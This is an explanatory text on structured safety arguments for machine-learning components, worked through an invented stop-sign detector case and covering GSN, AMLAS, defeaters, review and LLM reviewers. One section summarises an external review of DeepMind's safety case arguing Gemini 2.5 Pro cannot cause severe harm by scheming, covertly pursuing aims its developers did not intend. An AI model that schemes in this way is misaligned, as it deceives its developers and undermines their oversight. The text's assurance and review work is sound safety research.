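The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CAE argument as a rule that connects a claim to what engineers know or assume. A GSN strategy may state only how engineers divided the claim. The reason those parts are enough to support the claim then belongs in a justification, which is easy to leave out. Otherwise the two notations can express much the same argument.

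### A worked argument for the stop-sign detector

The outline below uses indentation instead of a diagram. Each claim (G) has its support beneath it, along with any context (C), assumption (A) or justification (J). S marks a strategy and Sn a solution. Brackets show the safety requirements and hazard log entries behind each claim. The evidence is invented.

- G1: The stop-sign detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
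  - C1: The ODD: UK roads at up to 80 km/h, with visibility of at least 200 metres
  - C2: The car's design, including the object database and the map of signs
  - C3: The allocated requirements, which limit missed signs (H1-1, H1-2), false reports (H2-1) and misplaced signs (H2-2, H3-1)
  - A1: The system safety process has identified the right requirements.
  - S1: Argue over data and labels, testing, and monitoring.
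    - G2: The data and labels are good enough to train and test the detector.
      - G2.1: The images show many different signs in every condition, including fog (R-12; H1-1).
        - Sn1: Counts of signs and dates for each pair of conditions
      - G2.2: The training set contains advertising boards (R-14; H2-1).
        - Sn2: Count of different boards
      - G2.3: The labels meet their requirements in every weather condition (R-21 to R-25; H1-1).
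        - Sn3: Label audits and comparisons between labellers
    - G3: Tests show that the detector meets its requirements on the car's computer.
      - J1: Each approach to a sign counts as one case, because errors in successive frames are related.
      - G3.1: The detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of signs in fog (R-31; H1-1).
        - Sn4: Fog test with 29 misses in 4,200 approaches
      - G3.2: The compressed model finds distant signs early enough (R-33; H1-2).
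        - Sn5: Repeat of all safety tests on the compressed model
      - G3.3: The detector does not mistake advertising boards for stop signs (H2-1). *Undeveloped*
    - G4: The car responds safely when the detector fails, and the manufacturer acts on what it learns.
      - G4.1: The monitor catches at least 90 per cent of the signs that the detector misses in fog (R-38; H1-1).
        - Sn6: Replay of the 29 misses, with an alarm in time for each
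      - G4.2: Field events lead to a review of the hazard log (all entries). *Undeveloped*

There were 29 misses in the fog test's 4,200 independent approaches, so the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 0.95 per cent. Those 29 misses are also just enough to support the monitor's 90 per cent figure.

The outline leaves out H1-3 (the sign that the object database discards), the map (R-40) and the rule requiring three detections in a row (R-41). They lie outside the detector, so they belong in the safety case for the whole car.

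G3.3 is undeveloped because the team never wrote a requirement to test the detector on advertising boards, a gap already visible in the matrix of causes and clusters. A more serious gap is not marked with a diamond. C3 includes a limit on misplaced signs, but no claim below it covers the position the detector reports, and the label audits check only the boxes that people drew. Diamonds mark only the gaps that someone has noticed, so a reviewer also has to follow each hazard from the top of the argument to the evidence.

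### The patterns of Picardi and colleagues

The branch for data and labels has a different role from the branch for testing. Good images make it more likely that training succeeded and that the test results are right, but they don't make the car stop. A diagram that places the two branches side by side under G1 hides this difference.

In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present an argument whose main claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. Only verification results support this claim directly. The requirements, the model, the development data and the test data appear as context, and each has an assurance claim point where the team attaches a *confidence argument*. There, the team lists the properties the item should have and shows which activities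 achieved each one. For the model, these properties are good performance, robustness and interpretability.

This work extends a 2019 pattern for models that diagnose eye disease, which required confidence arguments but described them only briefly. Picardi and colleagues also place the claim about the model in a larger argument, alongside claims about its integration, monitoring and updates.

One of their examples shows how such an argument can go wrong. The model must correctly classify at least 98 per cent of images when the camera lens has a scratch of up to 1 millimetre. The evidence listed is that developers added artificial scratches to the training images and collected test images through lenses they had scratched in a laboratory. Both activities are sensible, but neither shows what accuracy the model reached, and a confidence argument based on activities also needs a measured result.

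### The six AMLAS patterns

AMLAS develops these ideas into one pattern for each of its six stages.

| Pattern | Main claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | The arguments about development and deployment |
| Requirements | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements, and these are a valid translation of the allocated ones | Verification; expert review or simulation |
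| Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | A report justifying the data requirements; checks that the data meet them |
| Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results; the development log |
| Verification | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement | Independent tests; formal proofs |
| Deployment | The component satisfies its allocated requirements once installed | Checks of the platform; integration tests; assurance during use |

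The scoping claim, G1 in the stop-sign outline, has four contexts: the component, the system, the environment and the allocated requirements. Paterson and colleagues say each may need its own confidence argument. They omit these arguments to keep the diagram clear.

The requirements pattern covers the claim that the car's safety requirements have been validly translated into requirements for the model. Experts can review the translation, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector meets the ML requirements and observe how it behaves. In the simulation, the stop-sign team should use the worst detector that still meets the requirements. A detector that always misses a tenth of the signs can reach the required mean average precision of 0.90, and the simulated car would drive past those signs. The team would then know that the translation is not valid before training a model.

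The pattern then divides the ML requirements into performance and robustness, and repeats the verification argument for each requirement. The data and learning arguments attach at assurance claim points, as in the work by Picardi and colleagues. Labels come under the accuracy of the data, so labelling has no separate branch.

In the learning pattern, three claims state that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate. All three rest on the development log, in which developers record their choices and reasons. In the stop-sign example, they choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it successfully in driving. They may also start from a network trained for an automated truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. The log doesn't show whether these reasons are good. For example, a truck's camera usually sits higher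 than a car's, and some of the truck's images may have been mislabelled.

Training produces several models that meet the requirements, so the developers plot missed signs against false reports for each model. They discard any model that another one beats on both counts. To choose among the rest, they decide how many false reports they would accept to avoid one missed sign. The safety lead should take part in that choice, and the log should refer to H1-1 and H2-1.

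The verification pattern has separate branches for tests and formal proofs. A proof has to show that a property holds for the model, its mathematical description has to match the real model and its environment, and the property has to express what the safety requirement was meant to achieve. For example, a proof that covers only a sign's class fails the last condition if the requirement also covers the sign's position.

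The deployment pattern returns to the component's requirements, so a good model score is no longer enough. One of its claims is that assurance during use will deal with any violation of the deployment assumptions, such as a new camera or unfamiliar weather. In the published diagram, this claim has the log of those assumptions as context but no evidence. The log can list what the car has to monitor but can't show that the monitor works, so the stop-sign team would have to add evidence like Sn6.

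### The assumption under the whole argument

A1 also appears in the AMLAS scoping pattern. If the system safety process has missed a requirement, every claim about the detector can be true while the car remains dangerous. For instance, if the hazard analysis considered only signs on posts, the detector could meet all its requirements and the car could still drive past a road worker holding up a stop sign.

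The assumption can also become false later. The component's requirements depend on how much backup it has from other equipment and from people. If a supervising driver would catch nine out of ten stop signs that the detector misses, the detector may miss ten times as many as it could without a driver. If the manufacturer later sells the car for use without a supervising driver, the car will run ten times as many stop signs, even though the detector hasn't changed and its test results are still valid.

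Hawkins and colleagues require the safety case for the whole system to support the assumption with a full argument and evidence. This division of work is reasonable, since a neural network specialist can't decide what a car should do at a junction, but it means nobody should present an AMLAS safety case on its own as proof that a vehicle is safe. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with guidance for the wider system, such as ISO 21448.

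### Arguing over hazards or over stages

The stop-sign outline follows the stages of work. The team could instead divide the argument by hazard, with one branch for entering a junction without stopping and another for braking without cause.

| | Branches for hazards | Branches for stages |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Whether the controls for one hazard are enough together | Whether each team has finished its work |
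| Easy to lose | A weakness, such as bad labels, that affects several hazards | The risk that remains from any one hazard |
| After a change to the data | Engineers check every branch that uses the data | Engineers start from the data branch but must trace the effects on each hazard |
| Typical blind spot | A hazard nobody has identified | A cause that fits no stage |

The outline has a gap of the last kind. It has no branch for training, so it has nowhere to address an objective that treats all confusions between signs as equally bad. The AMLAS learning pattern would add that branch.

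An argument over stages can miss a hazard such as H1-1. With the fleet figures used for the monitor, G3.1 and G4.1 can both be true while cars run 100 stop signs in fog each year and have one collision as a result. That scores 5 × 4 = 20 in the hazard log, well above the tolerable range.

A branch for the hazard would also include the map. If the map contains 95 of those 100 signs, cars run five of them a year and have a collision about once in 20 years. The score falls to 5 × 2 = 10, which is tolerable. But if the monitor already uses the map to detect missing signs, the team has counted the map's protection twice. When the argument is arranged by stages, nobody has a reason to do this calculation.

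I would structure the car's safety argument by hazard and the detector's by stage, and keep log numbers on every claim so that a reader can follow the argument by hazard or by stage. The drawback is that someone has to update the links whenever a requirement changes.

### A target and a duty to improve

Developers cannot use either arrangement to decide when to stop improving the detector. Nobody can show that 10,000 foggy images are enough and 9,000 are not. One solution is to split the argument near the top into two branches, each with its own criterion for accepting risk. In one branch, the developers argue that the detector meets a numerical target with a stated confidence. In the other, they argue that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

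Engineers can derive the target by requiring that the system add very little to the risk of death people already face, be at least as safe as an existing technical system, or cause fewer crashes than human drivers. Often no comparable technical system exists for a function that depends on machine learning. Using human drivers as the baseline can produce a less demanding target than using everyday mortality.

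The detector has to meet its target, and its risk has to be as low as practicable. If the best sign recogniser anyone can build misreads one stop sign in 200, its risk may be as low as practicable, but the car will still run stop signs regularly. If a detector meets its target but a cheap change would halve its misses, the target alone does not require the developers to make that change.

Dividing the argument this way also shows what each piece of evidence is for. Results from training and from the developers' own tests can support only the ALARP branch, because the developers used them to improve the model. Results on independent test data support only the target branch. The specification and the monitoring in operation matter for both. In the stop-sign outline, the audit of training labels would therefore belong to the ALARP branch as a measure to reduce risk, and the audit of test labels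 would belong to the target branch because the accuracy of the measured miss rate depends on them.

For the ALARP branch, developers track how much each measure helps. If 5,000 more foggy images reduce the miss rate in fog from 1 to 0.7 per cent and the next 5,000 reduce it only to 0.68 per cent, they can reasonably stop collecting images. But if the target is 0.5 per cent, they have to try another measure or exclude fog from the ODD.

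Reviewers can challenge both branches. They can dispute that the developers tried the right measures, because little is known about which ones work best. They can also question the target, which is based on limited experience because few such systems have been in use for long. Data from cars on the road could strengthen both branches over time.

### Arguments for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of structured safety arguments, most of them about AI. They found three common weaknesses. Many arguments rely on a system being no worse than another but don't include how safe the other one is. Many lack criteria for how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence has to be. At most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring and decisions during operation.

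Their own method is mainly for generative and other advanced AI, where developers discover some abilities only after training. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into four patterns. These cover risks discovered during evaluation, systems with no agreed right answers, repeated updates, and decisions involving several thresholds.

The pattern for updates is the most useful one for the stop-sign team. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Support for this claim includes a controlled update process, no statistically significant decline from the previous version, safety indicators within preset limits, and a record of who approved the new version.

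Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to increase the miss rate by 10 per cent, ten updates can multiply it by 2.6 even though every comparison passed. A small test also rarely finds a statistically significant decline, so a team that tests less is more likely to pass. The stop-sign team should therefore also test every version against the original target, with enough approaches to stop signs to detect a breach.

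Lee and colleagues applied the pattern for systems without agreed right answers to evaluating government tenders. Their reasoning resembles a claim that a self-driving car is no worse than a human driver, although evaluating tenders is not safety-critical. Two human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0 per cent of cases. When the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them, the figure was 2.8 per cent. The trial used 200 synthetic tenders, so the difference is less than one tender.

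Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse, because 2.8 per cent is below their acceptance limit of 5 per cent. But in their pattern the limit applies to the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points. Applied that way, the limit would have allowed inconsistency of up to 8 per cent, more than two and a half times the human figure. The pattern didn't prevent this mix-up, but it makes the argument explicit enough for a reader to notice it. Agreement between reviewers, like agreement between labellers, doesn't show that they are right.

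### Two complete applications

Researchers have used AMLAS to build a full safety argument, from the first claim to the evidence, for at least two systems. One is a wildfire alert system that uses machine learning to find fires in satellite data. According to Paterson and colleagues, its safety argument centres on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and covers how each AMLAS stage helps to control them.

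With only two hazards, readers can follow each one through the stages, which combines the advantages of both arrangements. Reducing one hazard also tends to increase the other, as with stop signs. If the system checks 10,000 patches of land a day, one of which is on fire, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alerts a day. Crews sent to false alerts may then reach the real fire late. The requirement on false alerts therefore has to reflect how rare fires are and how many crews are available, neither of which can be learned from the model.

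The other system is SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake for which Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case. Such a brake can fail to act when a pedestrian is in the car's path, or it can brake hard for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Borg and colleagues stress the importance of a clear context, good safety requirements, and returning to earlier stages when later ones reveal a problem. They published both the software and the safety case, so other engineers can inspect the argument together with the system.

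SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, and its ODD is deliberately small, so its evidence can support a claim only about simulated pedestrians in a few conditions. To extend the claim to a real street, engineers would need many more requirements and tests, and evidence that the simulated images match those from a real camera.

Paterson and colleagues value the SMIRK study because an independent team carried it out. They claim only that such studies provide some evidence that AMLAS is applicable, and their own evaluation is still under way. They list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence stay valid in use.

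## How safety arguments are checked and what the objections are

People who did not write the stop-sign argument have to check it before anyone relies on it. Usually the developer reviews its own safety case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, explain why the authority's review is difficult. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and its reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment mainly on how it is presented.

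### Four stages of review

Tim Kelly proposed a four-stage review, which the GSN standard now uses. The reviewer first identifies the argument's claims and how its parts connect. She then looks for errors of form, such as two goals with the same number. Next, she checks whether the argument includes enough detail for a reader to judge it. "Replay of the 29 misses", the evidence for the stop-sign monitor, fails this check because it doesn't explain what the testers replayed.

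In the last stage, she criticises the argument itself. For the stop-sign detector, she would ask questions like these:

- Does each step follow? The top claim doesn't follow from the test claims, because none of them covers the limit on misplaced signs.
- Is the evidence relevant? The claim concerns the compressed model on the car's computer, so she checks which model missed 29 signs in the fog test.
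- Is it sufficient? With 29 misses in 4,200 approaches, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.
- Are the assumptions true? That calculation treats the approaches as independent, so she counts the different signs and foggy days in the drive logs.
- What would defeat the claim?

### Three defeaters for the claims about fog

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a second fog test in which the detector missed 90 of 4,500 signs. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the fog test used an older model. An extension of GSN lets reviewers draw a defeater in the diagram and link it to the element it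 challenges.

The two claims about fog in the stop-sign argument are that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of signs and that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of those misses. The table lists three undercutting defeaters.

| Defeater | Why it matters | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Some test frames come from the same roads as the training frames | The detector may have memorised those junctions | Position records for both sets, and the miss rate on new roads alone |
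| The labels share the detector's blind spot | A sign that both overlooked never entered the test | A road survey of signs, made without the images or the detector |
| The monitor has never run in fog | Fog may defeat the monitor along with the detector | The monitor's response to the original foggy recordings |

In this invented case, the position records show that 1,680 of the 4,200 test approaches lead to signs that also appear in the training set. The detector missed the sign on 4 of these approaches and on 25 of the other 2,520. Its miss rate is about 1 per cent for signs outside the training set and 0.24 per cent for signs in it. A test of 2,520 approaches supports the original claim only if the detector misses at most 16 signs. More driving probably won't help, because the measured rate is already at the claimed limit. The team can improve the detector or claim only that it misses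 fewer than 1.4 per cent of signs. The weaker claim means a higher residual risk in the hazard log, so the risk owner has to approve it.

The second defeater would succeed if the survey found just three foggy approaches where both the labellers and the detector had overlooked the sign. That would bring the total to 32 misses, and the claim holds only with at most 31, even if all 4,200 approaches had been on new roads. If the survey finds no such approaches, it resolves the doubt for permanent signs. The survey may not list temporary signs, though, so a reviewer could challenge that answer too.

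To check the third defeater, the reviewer opens the file on the monitor test. In the "replay", the testers drove to the 29 junctions again on clear days and deleted the sign from the detector's output. The monitor raised the alarm every time, but they never tested it in fog.

The team can run the monitor on the original foggy recordings instead. If it raises the alarm in time for all 29 misses, the 90 per cent claim holds. If it fails once, the team needs a new set of 46 misses with at most one failure, which would take about 6,700 foggy approaches at the detector's measured miss rate. Neither result would show how often the monitor raises false alarms, because all these junctions have a stop sign that applies to the car.

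### Adelard's patterns for doubt and trust

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their argument templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. One template separates statistical confidence from other doubts. The team states a claim with an initial level of confidence, lists its defeaters, and restates the claim with a revised level. It must also justify how it combined the statistical confidence with the other doubts. For the fog test, the initial level is 95 per cent, which allows only for chance. The defeaters include the overlap between roads, the shared blind spot and the clear-day monitor test.

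Revising confidence is often a matter of judgement. Engineers address each defeater until they no longer consider it a significant source of doubt, then treat the revised confidence as equal to the original. They may address a defeater by adding new evidence or a new claim to the argument, or they may judge it not applicable.

A second template deals with trust in the evidence. A report that appears to show a result supports the claim only if it is trustworthy, which may mean consistent, traceable and reliable. The evidence that the report is trustworthy must also be trustworthy, and so on without end. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the team can argue for grounds for trust once, in a separate branch, where many parts of a case rely on them. The stop-sign team could end the chain at records that the developers can't alter.

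Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at two workshops in 2020 with defence staff and outside experts. Their list for monitors includes alarms so sensitive that they make the whole system unsafe, and a sensor and monitor that both perform poorly in the same situations. The remedies include more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim and a different argument. The list is a useful prompt for reviewers, but some of the remedies lack detail. For tests that don't cover all the conditions, the remedy is to "perform additional testing", so the reviewer still has to work out which tests to add.

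### Confirmation bias

Engineers whose job is to show that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson objects to safety cases because of this tendency, called *confirmation bias*. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that people involved in it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. The contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, plainer "risk cases" written by people who knew the system, rather than an end to safety cases.

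Bloomfield and colleagues offer a partial answer called the *counter-case*, an argument that the original claim is false. A reviewer of the stop-sign detector would look for the best evidence that the car will run stop signs in fog. This would give her a good reason to read the monitor file, whereas someone defending the original claim might read only the title.

A counter-case works only if its author has access to the evidence and enough independence to publish an unwelcome result. It also introduces a bias in the other direction, because a determined critic can find fault with any argument. Reviewers therefore have to separate faults that would change the decision from those that wouldn't. The objection still applies wherever the developer chooses the reviewers and decides what they may see.

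### Safety cases at AI companies

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a safety case, published in 2025, in which Google DeepMind argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and they wrote three counter-cases.

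The reviewers compared the published case with what engineers produce for other safety-critical systems. The case described three threats in prose, but had no structured hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings. It did not argue that the list of threats was complete. It also set no quantitative risk target, so the reviewers could not determine how strong the evidence had to be. The case didn't define severe harm or make clear whether the system consisted of the model alone or also included its tools and safeguards.

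The missing documents may exist inside Google DeepMind. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised the company for publishing a case that others could inspect.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the guidelines cover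 this kind of training but not deployment.

To counter confirmation bias, the guidelines also require a second team member to write a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond to the report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissenter, however, works for the same company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. This goes further than the September statement but doesn't establish how rigorous the cases are.

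### Numbers for confidence

Some researchers propose calculating a single number for confidence in a whole safety argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and showed that the methods can also give implausible answers.

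A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims and experts put their confidence in each at 0.95. They then learn that nobody has tested the monitor in fog and lower that claim to 0.20. The effect on the total depends on how they combine the figures:

| Rule for combining the ten figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.13 |
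| Lowest | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Averaging the support for each claim can make an argument look strong even when one essential claim has almost no support. Multiplying the values assumes that doubts about the claims are independent, which isn't true when there is a shared blind spot. A team could also choose whichever combination rule gives the answer it wants.

Supporters of structured arguments concede much of this. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic and expect qualitative judgements in many situations. Barrett and colleagues considered calculating how strongly each piece of evidence supported the claims in the DeepMind case. They reported verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" instead, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who graded the evidence found that grading made them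 examine it carefully, but that the grades were not directly useful.

The objection is therefore valid against a single figure for a whole argument, but it doesn't apply to the statistics of one test. The 95 per cent figure for the fog test has a defined meaning, and a reviewer can check the conditions under which it holds.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Developers in safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for over fifty years, and Yu and colleagues list several standards that endorse them. This acceptance doesn't show that the method prevents accidents, and critics object that there is little experimental evidence of an effect on safety. Such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare and an industry that introduces safety cases often changes its inspections, training and rules as well.

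The DeepMind review is a small example of this difficulty. Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method with revealing important concerns, but they also report that reviewers had already noticed many of them when first reading the case individually, before the structured analysis. The number of concerns each reviewer found at that stage clearly depended on experience with AI and safety assurance, so expertise may have mattered more than the method. The reviewers had also studied the method the week before, so the first reading was not a clean test of reviewing without it. Bloomfield, a member of the team, helped develop the method, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

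Researchers could test whether GSN helps reviewers find errors by writing the stop-sign argument once in GSN and once in prose, planting the same ten flaws in both, and randomly assigning each reviewer one version. They would then compare the number of flaws found per hour. This experiment would not test whether cars with a GSN argument have fewer collisions, so the objection about accidents would remain even if reviewers found flaws faster with GSN.

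### Patterns filled in without thought

An argument pattern saves work, but a team can fill in its blanks without asking whether the argument fits the system. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of template. A legal template for a will leaves only the details to the user because a lawyer has already done the thinking, while a word-processor template handles routine matters and leaves the thinking to the writer. They intend their own templates to support the engineer's reasoning, so they discuss the difficulties of each one.

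They also judge their templates by whether users can still think beyond them. They reported a good reception but had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle. So their reply is a sensible intention, with little evidence that engineers will use the templates that way.

It is easy to spot a blank that was never filled in when an argument template was used. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the main claim in the DeepMind case still referred to "AI model X in deployment Y", although the evidence concerned particular models. A blank filled with the wrong thing is harder to find because the sentence still reads well, as "The {monitor} detects failures, as shown by {test}" does when the test is the clear-day replay.

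The stop-sign team could require every branch to have at least one defeater that refers to the team's own roads, images or test files. Nobody can copy a defeater such as "1,680 test approaches lead to signs in the training set" from a pattern. Teams can still write defeaters thoughtlessly, so the reviewer should write some of them.

### Language models as reviewers

Other researchers have used language models to draft assurance arguments and to propose defeaters. Yu and colleagues tested whether models can review finished arguments. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025, review four assurance cases written by people. They used three styles of prompt and Kelly's four stages as criteria, and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

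All four models sometimes made false statements, and all overlooked some unsupported goals. In a case for a pain-relief pump, two different goals had the label G3. Only one lacked evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels, but a short conventional program could find every one.

The models were more useful for checking form than for criticizing the argument, which is where reviewers need the most help. Their best average usefulness scores were 1.55 for form and 2.7 for criticism, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). However, one good challenge from DeepSeek-R1 was that a single set of test logs might not cover both of the claims it supported about a driving system, one on design and one on operation.

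These scores are not error rates, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case and so could not calculate what share of them the models found or how many of the models' criticisms were wrong. One person scored all 960 reviews, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The models' own ratings of the cases agreed about as often as expected by chance (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15), which may partly be because the models gave most cases middling ratings, leaving little variation to agree on. Newer models may do better, and the experiment with planted flaws would give error rates for them and for people.

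Until such results exist, the stop-sign team can ask a model for extra defeaters after its human reviewers have finished their own list. The model that drafted the argument may repeat its own mistakes, as a copy of the detector would, so the team should use a different one. The reviewers also have to give the model the underlying files. In the experiment, the models wrongly reported problems with documents they had not received. In the stop-sign case, the title "Replay of the 29 misses" does not show that the testers drove on clear days.
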